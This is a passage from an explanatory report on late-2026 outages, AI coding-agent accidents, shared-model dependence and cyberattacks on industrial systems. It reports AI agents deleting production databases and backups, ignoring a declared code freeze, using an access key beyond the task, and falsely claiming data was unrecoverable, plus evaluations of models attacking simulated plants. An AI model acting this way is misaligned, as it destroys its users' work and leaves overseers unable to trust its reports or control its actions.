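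United's problem on the same day delayed some flights. The pilots' union said the problem involved several applications, including those used to send messages to crews. United denied any connection with cybersecurity but gave no technical cause. Marriott's statement about its login failure the next day was also brief. The company said it had found no sign of an attack.

Apple gave slightly more detail, saying that an internal update had caused outages on the morning of 17 November and that many systems were running again. A few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users had reported problems. The update may have fixed security flaws, but companies also update their systems to add features or replace equipment.

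A classified internal network at the NSA slowed down on 17 November, which attracted attention because of what the agency does. The NSA attributed the slowdown to "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its most important systems were still working. The word "scheduled" suggests that the work was not an emergency, though agencies can schedule urgent patches too.

### Could hurried patching connect them?

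Nicole Perlroth and others raised the possibility that a rush to repair flaws had contributed to the outages. The surge in published flaws in 2026 makes this worth taking seriously. It could also be true even if every organisation explained its outage honestly, because "maintenance", "an internal update" and "a software bug" could all be truthful descriptions of a hurried patch that went wrong.

The same flexibility makes the idea hard to test. Almost any change to a computer system fits one of those descriptions, and changes caused many outages long before AI could find flaws. For example, the FAA found that contract workers had caused the 2023 ground stop by deleting critical files, though people at first feared a cyberattack then too, according to NPR. In 2009, a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router, leading to an FAA outage that delayed 820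 flights.

The outages with the most detailed evidence also fit the patching explanation worst. The Microsoft defect dated from July, and the FAA failure came from replacing a telephone-era line. Patching could have contributed to some of the five smaller outages. The owners of the affected systems could settle the matter by publishing what they changed, why they changed it and whether they shortened the usual tests. No independent body routinely investigates such outages, so the public has to rely on what the owners choose to release.

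### Does the cluster need a common cause?

Seven well-known organisations had outages in six days. Whether that is surprising depends on how often such outages normally happen. No complete count exists, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. If 500 organisations are prominent enough for their failures to make the national news, and each has a noticeable failure once every five years, there would be 100 a year, or about two a week.

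If outages are independent and equally likely on any day, the number in a given period follows a *Poisson distribution*, which gives the chance of each possible number of events from the average alone. If the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. At 100 outages a year, the average for six days is 100 × 6 ÷ 365, or about 1.64. The chance of seven or more outages in a given six-day period is one minus the total chance of zero to six, which is about 0.16%, or 1 in 640.

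That figure would be appropriate if someone had picked out 12 to 17 November in advance, but people noticed the period because it contained so many outages. Seven outages in six days in March would have alarmed them just as much. A year contains 360 overlapping six-day periods, and multiplying 360 by 0.16% gives 56%. That is too high, because one cluster of outages can fall in several of these periods. A standard correction brings the chance of such a cluster in a year down to roughly 30%.

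An event with a 1 in 640 chance would be strong evidence that something unusual had happened. An event that would happen by luck in about three years out of ten is not. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed outages a year | Average in six days | Chance of seven or more in one fixed six-day period | Chance of at least one such period in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | about 1 in 40,000 | less than 1% |
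| 100 | 1.6 | about 1 in 640 | roughly 30% |
| 200 | 3.3 | about 1 in 20 | almost certain |

If there are normally only 50 such outages a year, the November cluster would be very hard to explain by chance, but at 200 a year, a cluster like it would be expected almost every year. The list includes failures as small as a hotel chain's login problem and an Apple fault that a few thousand people reported, so a rate of 100 a year or more seems more plausible than 50.

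The calculation also gives a hotel login failure the same weight as a national ground stop, although failures like those at Microsoft and the FAA are much rarer than the others. Nationwide ground stops have happened only twice since the terrorist attacks of September 2001, in 2023 and 2026. Suppose outages as serious as the Microsoft and FAA failures happen, in any industry, three times a year on average. The chance of at least two in a given six-day period is then about 1 in 850, and the chance that two fall within six days of each other at some point in a year is about 13%. If such outages happen only once a year on average, the yearly chance falls to under 2%.

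The two large failures are a more striking coincidence than the longer list, but their causes are also the best known. Engineers traced one to a defect in Microsoft's gateway software and the other to a faulty fibre line in Arkansas. These faults had no known connection, and their closeness in time is not enough to suggest one. A statistical test is most useful when nobody knows the causes, so the small chance of these two failures happening together matters much less.

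Outages are not fully independent. They are more likely on working days, during heavy traffic, and when companies are making many changes. Retailers and banks often avoid changing their systems during the Christmas shopping season, so engineers may hurry to finish work in early and mid-November. This would make November clusters more common than the Poisson calculation suggests. If the outages did have a common cause, it could simply be the time of year.

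### Attention and the longer record

News coverage probably made the cluster look larger than it was. Microsoft's outage began on a Thursday, and the ground stop followed about 27 hours later. All five smaller failures came in the next two working days, when reporters and the public were already looking for signs of an attack. In a normal week, national news outlets would probably not have listed a short login failure at Marriott alongside a slowdown at the NSA.

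The table gives a sense of how much media attention could affect the chance of a cluster of reports. Suppose news organisations normally report 100 outages a year, but heavy interest makes them report twice as large a share of the failures that happen. They would then report 200 a year, even though computer systems were no less reliable than before. The chance of seven or more reports in a given six-day period would rise about thirtyfold, from 1 in 640 to about 1 in 20.

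A longer record with fixed rules for inclusion would be much better evidence. It might include every outage that stopped a service for at least an hour and affected at least a million people, whether or not it made the news. The Uptime Institute's regular surveys of data-centre operators help track trends over several years, but an annual survey cannot show whether one week was abnormal. A survey about data-centre power, cooling and equipment could also miss failures elsewhere, such as a faulty installation at a remote radio site.

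The best test of the patching explanation would compare several months of outages with the same months in earlier years. If the normal rate is 100 a year, three months would average 25 outages. If hurried patching raised that by half, to about 38, the increase would be noticeable, because the chance of 38 or more at the normal rate is only about 1%. Over six days, the same increase would raise the average from 1.6 outages to 2.5, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

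Investigators would then need to check whether the extra outages followed security patches. If the outages mostly followed new features or equipment replacements, AI's success at finding flaws would be a poor explanation. If they followed patches released under unusually short deadlines, the case that AI contributed would be much stronger, even if AI played no part in the Microsoft and FAA failures.

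## What goes wrong when AI writes and runs software?

AI agents have deleted companies' live databases, and an AI tool's bad advice contributed to at least one disruption of Amazon's online shop. These failures happened without an attacker, but most affected only one company. None came close to the scale of CrowdStrike's faulty update or Microsoft's email outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with that outage, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026).

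AI can write faulty code for the same reasons people do, such as misunderstanding what a customer wants or overlooking an unusual case. It also writes so quickly that engineers have less time to check each change. A team with 25 hours a week to review code can spend 30 minutes on each of 50 changes, but only 15 minutes on each of 100. The danger grows when the AI is an *agent*, a model that can run commands and change files itself, because an agent that misunderstands a system can do as much damage as its permissions allow.

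### Agents that deleted live data

Programmers normally try out changes on a test system before applying them to *production*, the live system that customers use. In the best-documented accidents, an AI agent had access to production without its user realising.

In July 2025, the software business community SaaStr was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. After nine days, when the agent's queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had assumed that the test version of the app used a separate database, but there was only one.

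SaaStr had declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the instruction existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it. The agent then falsely told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Replit began separating test and production databases automatically and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

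A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with a single command. The outage lasted 30 hours.

PocketOS kept its data with the cloud company Railway, which gave its own account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access key on the user's computer. The key gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task required. Someone who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface the agent used erased data immediately. Railway later recovered all the data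 and added the 48-hour delay to that interface too.

Better models haven't ended these accidents. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) describes a July case in which the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. This time backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. In SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mishandled junctions, folders that point to another location on the disk.

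*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The count doesn't measure how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed safely. If they did 100 million tasks over the same period, 188 accidents would be fewer than two per million. But many other accidents probably never became public.

### Amazon's disruptions

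In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder (2026), Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes a report that several anonymous employees blamed the tool.

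Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the outage, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. Amazon still began requiring a second person to review access to production systems.

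These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Kiro deleted the system, AI was the direct cause, and the excessive permissions made the deletion possible. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them. An ordinary program deletes only what someone programmed it to delete, while an agent may delete something as a step towards another goal, as one did at PocketOS.

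In March, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. One of them, on 5 March, stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages.

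Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI". Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, ridiculed that distinction. By Amazon's description, AI was a contributing cause, because the engineer acted on the tool's advice.

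An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor to an incident on 2 March, according to *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. This may be the incident that Amazon blamed on the wiki. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, which it attributed to a software deployment, so the incident with the clearest link to AI accounted for a small share of the orders lost in the two incidents.

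NDTV reported that Amazon then ordered a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, which required two reviews of every change. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Both could be true if the reset covered all changes, whether or not engineers used AI to make them.

### More changes, or worse ones?

The number of failures depends on how many changes engineers make and what share of those changes fail. AI has clearly increased the number of changes. GitHub, where many of the world's programmers store and review code, began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale, mainly because work by AI agents was growing rapidly.

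GitHub's capacity has not always kept up with demand. GitHub (2026) describes five incidents in August, including one on 6 August that lasted nearly 11 hours. That day, a routine update briefly took some servers out of use, and the rest were already so close to their limits that the extra traffic overloaded them. On 26 August, a burst of activity overwhelmed a database, and GitHub acknowledged that its shared infrastructure had not kept pace with growth. AI probably contributed to these failures by generating so much of the traffic, although AI-written code did not cause them.

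The GitHub incidents come closer to systemic failure than the deleted databases do, because thousands of organisations use GitHub to test and release software. If it fails during an emergency like the one over PHP, many of them may be unable to send out a patch.

Whether each change has become riskier is harder to establish. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of those surveyed, 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The figure could be this high even if AI doesn't make changes any riskier. For example, if AI helps with half of a company's changes, these fail as often as the others, and the company has four incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about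 94%.

Two other results from the survey are more worrying. About 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it, and 93% of the leaders said that a false statement by an AI had led their staff to misdiagnose a fault. Both problems could make outages last longer, even if outages don't become more common.

Studies with a comparison group are more useful. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023) and *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023) describe experiments in which only some participants could use AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The code-review company CodeRabbit, which argues that a growing share of software changes fail, compared AI-assisted changes with human ones in 2025. Google's DORA research programme surveys technology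 workers every year, and the software company Cortex tracks its customers' changes and incidents.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 people, with or without AI | significantly less secure code with AI |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students, with or without AI | at most about 10% more critical security bugs with AI |
| He and colleagues | 807 projects that adopted Cursor, 1,380 that did not | about 30% more warnings from automated checks |
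| CodeRabbit | 320 AI-assisted changes, 150 human ones | 1.7 times as many issues per change |
| DORA, 2024 | survey respondents with more or less AI use | 7.2% lower stability for a 25% rise in AI adoption |
| Cortex | one year against the previous one | 20% more changes per author, 23.5% more incidents per change |

Only the two security experiments assigned people to use AI or not, and they used models far weaker than those of 2026. The Cursor study has the best comparison group for ordinary software development, but a project that grows faster will collect more warnings even if its code is no worse. CodeRabbit counted problems that its own product flagged, many of which would never cause an outage. DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 people in 2025 found that teams using more AI delivered more software but were still less stable. That could be partly because teams under pressure both adopt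 AI and make more mistakes.

In Cortex's figures, changes per author rose 20% and incidents per change rose 23.5%, so each author had about 48% more incidents (1.20 × 1.235 = 1.48). Riskier changes account for slightly more than half of that increase, and the larger number of changes accounts for the rest. However, Cortex had no comparison group of similar companies that didn't use AI, so other trends could explain part of the increase.

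Together, these studies suggest that AI makes each change somewhat riskier, at least where testing and review haven't kept pace. The evidence for AI's effect on the number of changes is much stronger. A large company could measure the risk per change by randomly choosing which tasks its engineers may do with AI, then counting how many of the resulting changes it has to undo or repair within 90 days. It would need about 8,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6%.

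### Rewriting old COBOL systems

Many banks, insurers and governments still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. The programmers who understand them are retiring, and often nobody wrote down why the code works as it does. AI can read such a program, explain its rules in plain English and rewrite it in a modern language. That could remove one of the main obstacles to replacing old systems.

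The rewritten program also has to reproduce behaviour that nobody thought to mention. For example, COBOL drops the digits it has no room for unless the programmer specifies rounding. Suppose a bank's old program rounds daily interest to the nearest cent and the new one always rounds down. The average customer would lose half a cent a day, but with 10 million accounts the error would total $50,000 a day. Other programs might depend on the order in which the old system processed payments overnight, or on an odd date format it produced.

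A bank can catch many such errors by running both programs on the same transactions and comparing the results. But if a random sample of a million transactions shows no differences, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in a million differ. At 50 million transactions a day, that could still mean 150 errors a day. A month of testing would also miss calculations that run only at the end of the year.

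Large migrations can go badly even without AI. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their online accounts. The bank took until December to return to normal, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. AI would make such projects cheaper, so more banks would probably attempt them, some of them at the same time.

AI-assisted conversion will probably reduce the risk for organisations that move one part at a time and can switch back to the old system. It is much riskier for those that use AI to meet a deadline they couldn't otherwise meet. If many banks used the same conversion tool, they could also end up with the same error, leading to a common-mode failure.

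### Dependence on a few models

Many organisations now rely on the same few AI models, so a fault at one provider can affect many of them at once. On 27 August 2026, the company that ran the model Kimi K3 for GitHub's coding assistant had technical trouble, and more than half of the requests to that model failed at the worst point. People who had chosen another model were unaffected, and GitHub's automatic model selection used a different one.

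In a larger outage, switching providers could overload the remaining ones, much as rerouted traffic overloaded Microsoft's email servers. If three providers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of requests and the largest one fails, each of the other two would have to handle 67% more requests.

Rival AI services can also depend on the same supplier. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took ChatGPT offline along with many other services. The following month, a fault at Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a business that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have found both unavailable.

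An AI tool can also get worse without going offline. According to Tessl (2026), Anthropic explained in April 2026 that a few small changes to settings, memory handling and instructions had together made its coding tool, Claude Code, less effective. The underlying model had not changed. Users may take weeks to notice such a decline, which is harder to see than an outage.

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose takes the next name from the same flawed list, whereas an independent ranking might have revealed a better candidate. Each firm does better with the algorithm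 whatever the other does, but together they can end up with worse employees than if neither had used it.

The same problem could arise in security. Suppose each bank's staff miss 15% of new fraud schemes, while an AI model misses 10%. Each bank would sensibly choose the model. But if two banks' staff make mistakes independently, only 2.25% of schemes get past both (0.15 × 0.15), compared with 10% if both banks use the same model.

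Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models and found that, in one set of exam questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A company that uses one model to check another's code should therefore expect the checking model to miss many of the other's mistakes.

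Models repeat their mistakes in code as well as on exam questions. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Nearly 20% of the ready-made components that the models recommended did not exist, although the rate for commercial models was about 5%. When the researchers repeated a request ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker could publish a malicious component under one of those names and wait for programmers in many organisations to install it.

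Financial authorities were worried about shared AI models well before they warned about AI-assisted attacks in 2026. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board listed dependence on a few suppliers and similar behaviour by many firms as potential dangers. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, as they did before the 2008 financial crisis.

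British financial firms increasingly get their AI models from the same few suppliers. In a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. The survey did not test what would happen if one of these suppliers failed, which would depend on how firms use the models. A bank could manage for days without a model that summarises meetings, but it might have to stop payments within minutes if it lost one that approves them.

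Regulators could find out which banks are in the second position by asking them to switch off their main AI model for a day and recording which services stop. If the ten largest banks did this on the same day, regulators would also learn whether they all planned to rely on the same backup.

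## Could AI-assisted attacks stop power, water or other physical services?

Attackers can already stop physical services in one area for a few hours, and did so long before AI could help. AI will probably make such attacks more common by making utilities' office networks easier to break into. A blackout that covers a whole country for days is much harder to cause, because an attacker would have to control many kinds of equipment and stop staff from restarting it. In the best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026, investigators found very little sign of AI.

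### How operational technology differs from office computing

Operational technology works in a loop. A sensor takes a reading, such as the water level in a tank. A *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small, rugged computer, compares the reading with a target and adjusts a pump or valve. The loop may repeat many times a second. Operators in a control room monitor the process and send commands through a *SCADA* system, which collects readings from many sites.

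Plants can seldom stop for updates, so owners keep the same controllers for decades and change them as little as possible. Many older controllers execute any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it, because their designers assumed no outsider could reach them. That assumption was reasonable until companies connected the controllers to other networks so staff could monitor them remotely.

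Physical processes also have more slack than most software. A full water tower can supply a town for hours after its pumps stop, and a closed freezer stays cold for a while. To cut off the water, an attacker has to keep the pumps off until the tower is empty, while staff try to restart them. Electricity has much less slack, because supply must match demand from second to second.

### From a network to a turbine

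An attacker usually starts in the office network, or in equipment that lets staff and contractors connect from outside. The attacker must then cross into the plant's own network, work out what each controller does, change something that matters, and keep it changed while staff respond.

On 29 December 2025, attackers got through most of these stages at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people in Poland. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, traces the attack back to a wind farm with an internet-facing firewall. From there, the attackers entered a private mobile network that the regional electricity distributor used to communicate with its sites. Any device on that network could connect to any other, including a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password.

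The attackers began scanning the mobile network on 18 December and spent a week exploring the plant. On 29 December, they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at about 7 a.m. Half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

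The plant's managers first blamed the shutdown on contractors doing maintenance. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of similar events elsewhere that day. In November 2026 the public made the opposite mistake and suspected attacks when the causes were ordinary faults, such as the one that halted American flights. Outages caused by attacks and by faults look much the same from outside, so some attacks on utilities have probably been recorded as accidents.

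An attacker who gains access to a controller may still fail to cause a physical effect. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn such access into lasting physical effects, gives three reasons why a valid command may achieve nothing: it may change something irrelevant to the process, the controller's own program may overwrite it, or its effect may not last. For example, if an attacker opens a valve to drain a tank, the controller may close the valve again the next time it checks the water level.

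### What skilled attackers did in Ukraine

The first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Months earlier, the attackers had sent infected email attachments to staff at regional electricity companies. They stole passwords, studied the control systems and then used the operators' software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to US investigators.

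Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. The attackers had also wrecked devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so the companies had to operate parts of their networks manually for months.

A second attack, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, disconnected a single transmission substation near Kyiv. It cut about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's night-time consumption, and engineers restored supply in a little over an hour. Officials did not report how many customers lost power. This time, malware known as Industroyer sent the commands itself, using the communication protocols of substation equipment. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers also intended to disable protective equipment so that restoring power would cause lasting damage,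 but made mistakes.

The 2016 attack was technically more advanced, but it caused a shorter outage. Both blackouts were small compared with those that bad weather can cause. The 2015 attack cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours, which is at most 1.35 million customer-hours. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days.

### Why most attacks stay local

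Utilities buy controllers from several makers and program each one for a particular job, so an attack that works at one plant may not work at another. On the day of the heating plant attack, the same attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes the different methods they needed for different makers' equipment. They cut the farms' communications with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating. Even if all of them had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable because it had enough other capacity.

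Safety devices limit the damage when software fails, but they protect people and machinery much better than they protect the supply of power or water. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, even if the plant's computers are malfunctioning. In 2017, attackers tampered with the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt.

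All of these protections are weaker where sites share passwords or network settings. The Polish farms had different makes of controller, but many of the devices still had their default passwords. CERT Polska also found that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts at several sites, so one stolen password may give access to many of them. The private mobile network's risky configuration was also common in Poland and, as far as CERT Polska knows, is widespread in other countries.

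Safety logic gives less protection if it runs on the controller an attacker has taken over. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning with CISA and other agencies, describes attacks on water, energy and local government systems since at least March. The attackers changed what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarms and shutdown logic, which let equipment enter unsafe conditions without anyone knowing. The agencies advise owners of one common brand of controller to turn its physical switch to "run". This is a good defence because software cannot turn the switch.

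Manual recovery depends on having enough people. A contractor with 20 technicians who can each visit four sites a day could restore one site within hours, but would need almost nine days to restore 700. Many substations and wind farms have no staff on site, so technicians must drive there before they can start repairs.

### What Volt Typhoon's presence shows

In February 2024, CISA, the FBI and the US National Security Agency warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group mostly used administrators' own tools and stolen passwords, so its activity was hard to tell from normal work. The agencies were highly confident that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, because many of its targets had little value for ordinary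 spying. China denies involvement.

The warning shows that patient attackers could enter American utilities and stay there without help from today's AI. The absence of blackouts is weak evidence of safety, because a government that wants this access for a war has good reason not to use it before then.

But most of the known intrusions were in office networks, and an intruder there would still have much more to do before controlling a turbine. Dragos reported in 2025 that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts, where it took information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. That information would help with a later attack, but the theft does not show that the group could have cut the power, or for how long.

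Volt Typhoon also matters because an attacker who already has access can choose when to strike. If an attacker had access to 50 utilities and an independent 20% chance of causing a blackout at each, attacking them all on the same night would cause ten blackouts on average. The chance of at least five would be about 98%. Even if the utilities shared no equipment, they would have to share repair crews and spare parts afterwards.

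### What AI contributed to recent attacks

The clearest trace of AI in the Polish attacks came from a manufacturing company that the same group hit that day. The attackers targeted its office files with a *wiper*, a program that destroys files, and CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written part of it. That part contained nonsensical comments and overwrote only about two thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting everything would have been faster. CERT Polska's account of the turbine shutdown does not attribute any of it to AI.

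In the American attacks, the intruders connected to controllers that their owners had left exposed to the internet, using the manufacturers' own programming software. The FBI and its partners do not attribute any of the techniques they describe to AI.

AI did much more of the work in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, although only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic did not report any interference with industrial equipment.

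### The freezer attacks of autumn 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers raised the temperature in the refrigerators and freezers of about 700 French shops and food businesses. At one supermarket near Bordeaux, they extended a defrost cycle to eight hours and the temperature reached about 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026). French authorities say the attacks caused at least 15 fires and large losses of food, according to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). The same hackers caused moderate disruption at several small hydroelectric plants.

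A second wave three weeks later reached at least 11 countries. It affected three sites of France's national blood service. Monitoring equipment there raised the alarm before any stored products were lost, and it could do so because it did not depend on the controllers it monitored.

The attackers needed little skill to break in. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, said the French fridges were "connected directly to the internet with default passwords", according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Many of the controllers were discontinued models that no longer received updates. DomainTools Investigations called the method "trivial", because the attackers could do everything with the controllers' normal functions. They also didn't need to understand refrigeration, because a defrost setting is self-explanatory.

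Nobody has shown that AI was involved in the suspected cyberattacks on European supermarket freezers. In *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026), Martin reported that Belgium's cybersecurity agency did not yet know whether the attackers had used it. AI could have helped them find exposed controllers or write a script to change hundreds of settings at once, but people could do both without it, so on present evidence AI was at most a contributing cause.

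It is also uncertain who was responsible. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attacks and promised consequences (Satter and Stargardter, *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation*, 2026). Two pro-Russian groups claimed the attacks but gave no details that weren't already public, and Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state. If the director is right, a few amateurs can now damage food supplies across a continent.

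The freezer attacks were a common-mode failure, and they got around most of the limits that protect power stations. Hundreds of shops used the same few models of controller, often with the same passwords, and few had anyone watching at night. The makers already knew about the danger. Martin reported that Danfoss, which made some of the controllers, had told customers about earlier attacks on Russian and Israeli supermarkets in an October 2025 newsletter. In the same newsletter, Danfoss said it was ending support for these products, partly because new European rules meant to make old equipment safer would oblige it to keep providing security updates if it continued.

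### How AI performs on simulated industrial systems

AISI's simulated industrial control system, Cooling Tower, is the best public test of whether a model can get from a network to physical equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the model got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, and AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology. A month later, a newer version completed the test in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it was the first model to do so.

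With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, the result suggests that office-style security had partly protected the simulated plant, and models have quickly become better at getting past such security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the much harder range that OpenAI's models solved in December as an enterprise network, so it adds little direct evidence about controllers.

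A simulation can also make the physical stage too easy by leaving out the worn valves, undocumented repairs and operators who notice an odd noise in a real plant. Researchers have begun to build more specific tests, such as *CritBench* (2026) for digital electricity substations. *PLCBench* requires independent evidence at each stage, from first reaching a controller to causing a lasting physical effect. This is better than a single pass or fail because it would show which stage stops a model.

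### Does AI remove the need for specialists?

Few people know how to attack both computers and industrial equipment. That shortage has long protected utilities, but AI could weaken this protection. Attackers can use a model to interpret a controller's manual, explain an unfamiliar program or translate engineering notes. The attackers in the Polish case searched stolen email and files for material about SCADA systems. A model could analyze thousands of such documents in hours, a task that might take a person weeks.

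The opposing view is that the main obstacle is learning how a particular plant works now, down to what each valve does, rather than the general knowledge found in manuals. Stolen drawings may be out of date, and testing a command on live equipment can alert the operators. Even skilled attackers with time to prepare make mistakes. After a week inside the heating plant, the attackers failed to connect to some of its motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. In April 2026, Swedish authorities disclosed that pro-Russian hackers had tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant a year earlier, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

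Both views can be right about different targets. Knowledge of the physical equipment is probably still the harder part of attacking a large power station. Attacking an exposed freezer or a small pumping station with a labelled control screen never required much specialist skill, so there was little for AI to replace.

Even if AI helps only with the early stages, it could make successful attacks more common. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each. About 3% of attacks would succeed (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance to 90% for the two stages that involve ordinary computers, but doesn't help with the three that require knowledge of physical equipment such as turbines, about 10% would succeed (0.9² × 0.5³). If AI also made each attempt cheaper, attackers would make more of them.

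Attacks could succeed more often without becoming larger. Small utilities and businesses with exposed equipment are likely to suffer first, because they have the weakest security and the fewest people to restore service by hand. A national blackout would require attackers to succeed at many well-defended sites at once, and there is no public evidence that AI is bringing them close to doing that.

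An experiment could measure how much specialist skill AI replaces. Teams of office-security experts would attack a realistic test plant while industrial engineers defended it, and half the teams would use the best available model. If the teams with AI kept equipment stopped for several hours about as often as experienced industrial attackers did, the shortage of attackers with industrial skills would no longer offer much protection. If they reached the controllers quickly but the engineers restored the plant within minutes, utilities would do best to spend on backups, spare parts and people who know how to run the plant by hand.

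## Could AI break the encryption that computer systems share?

No publicly known AI result can break a widely used encryption method in practice. But in 2026, AI models badly weakened a signature method that the United States was considering as a standard. That year, they also found undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. Officials say there is no immediate threat, but outsiders can't check this because nobody has said publicly which methods are affected.

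### What encryption and signatures protect

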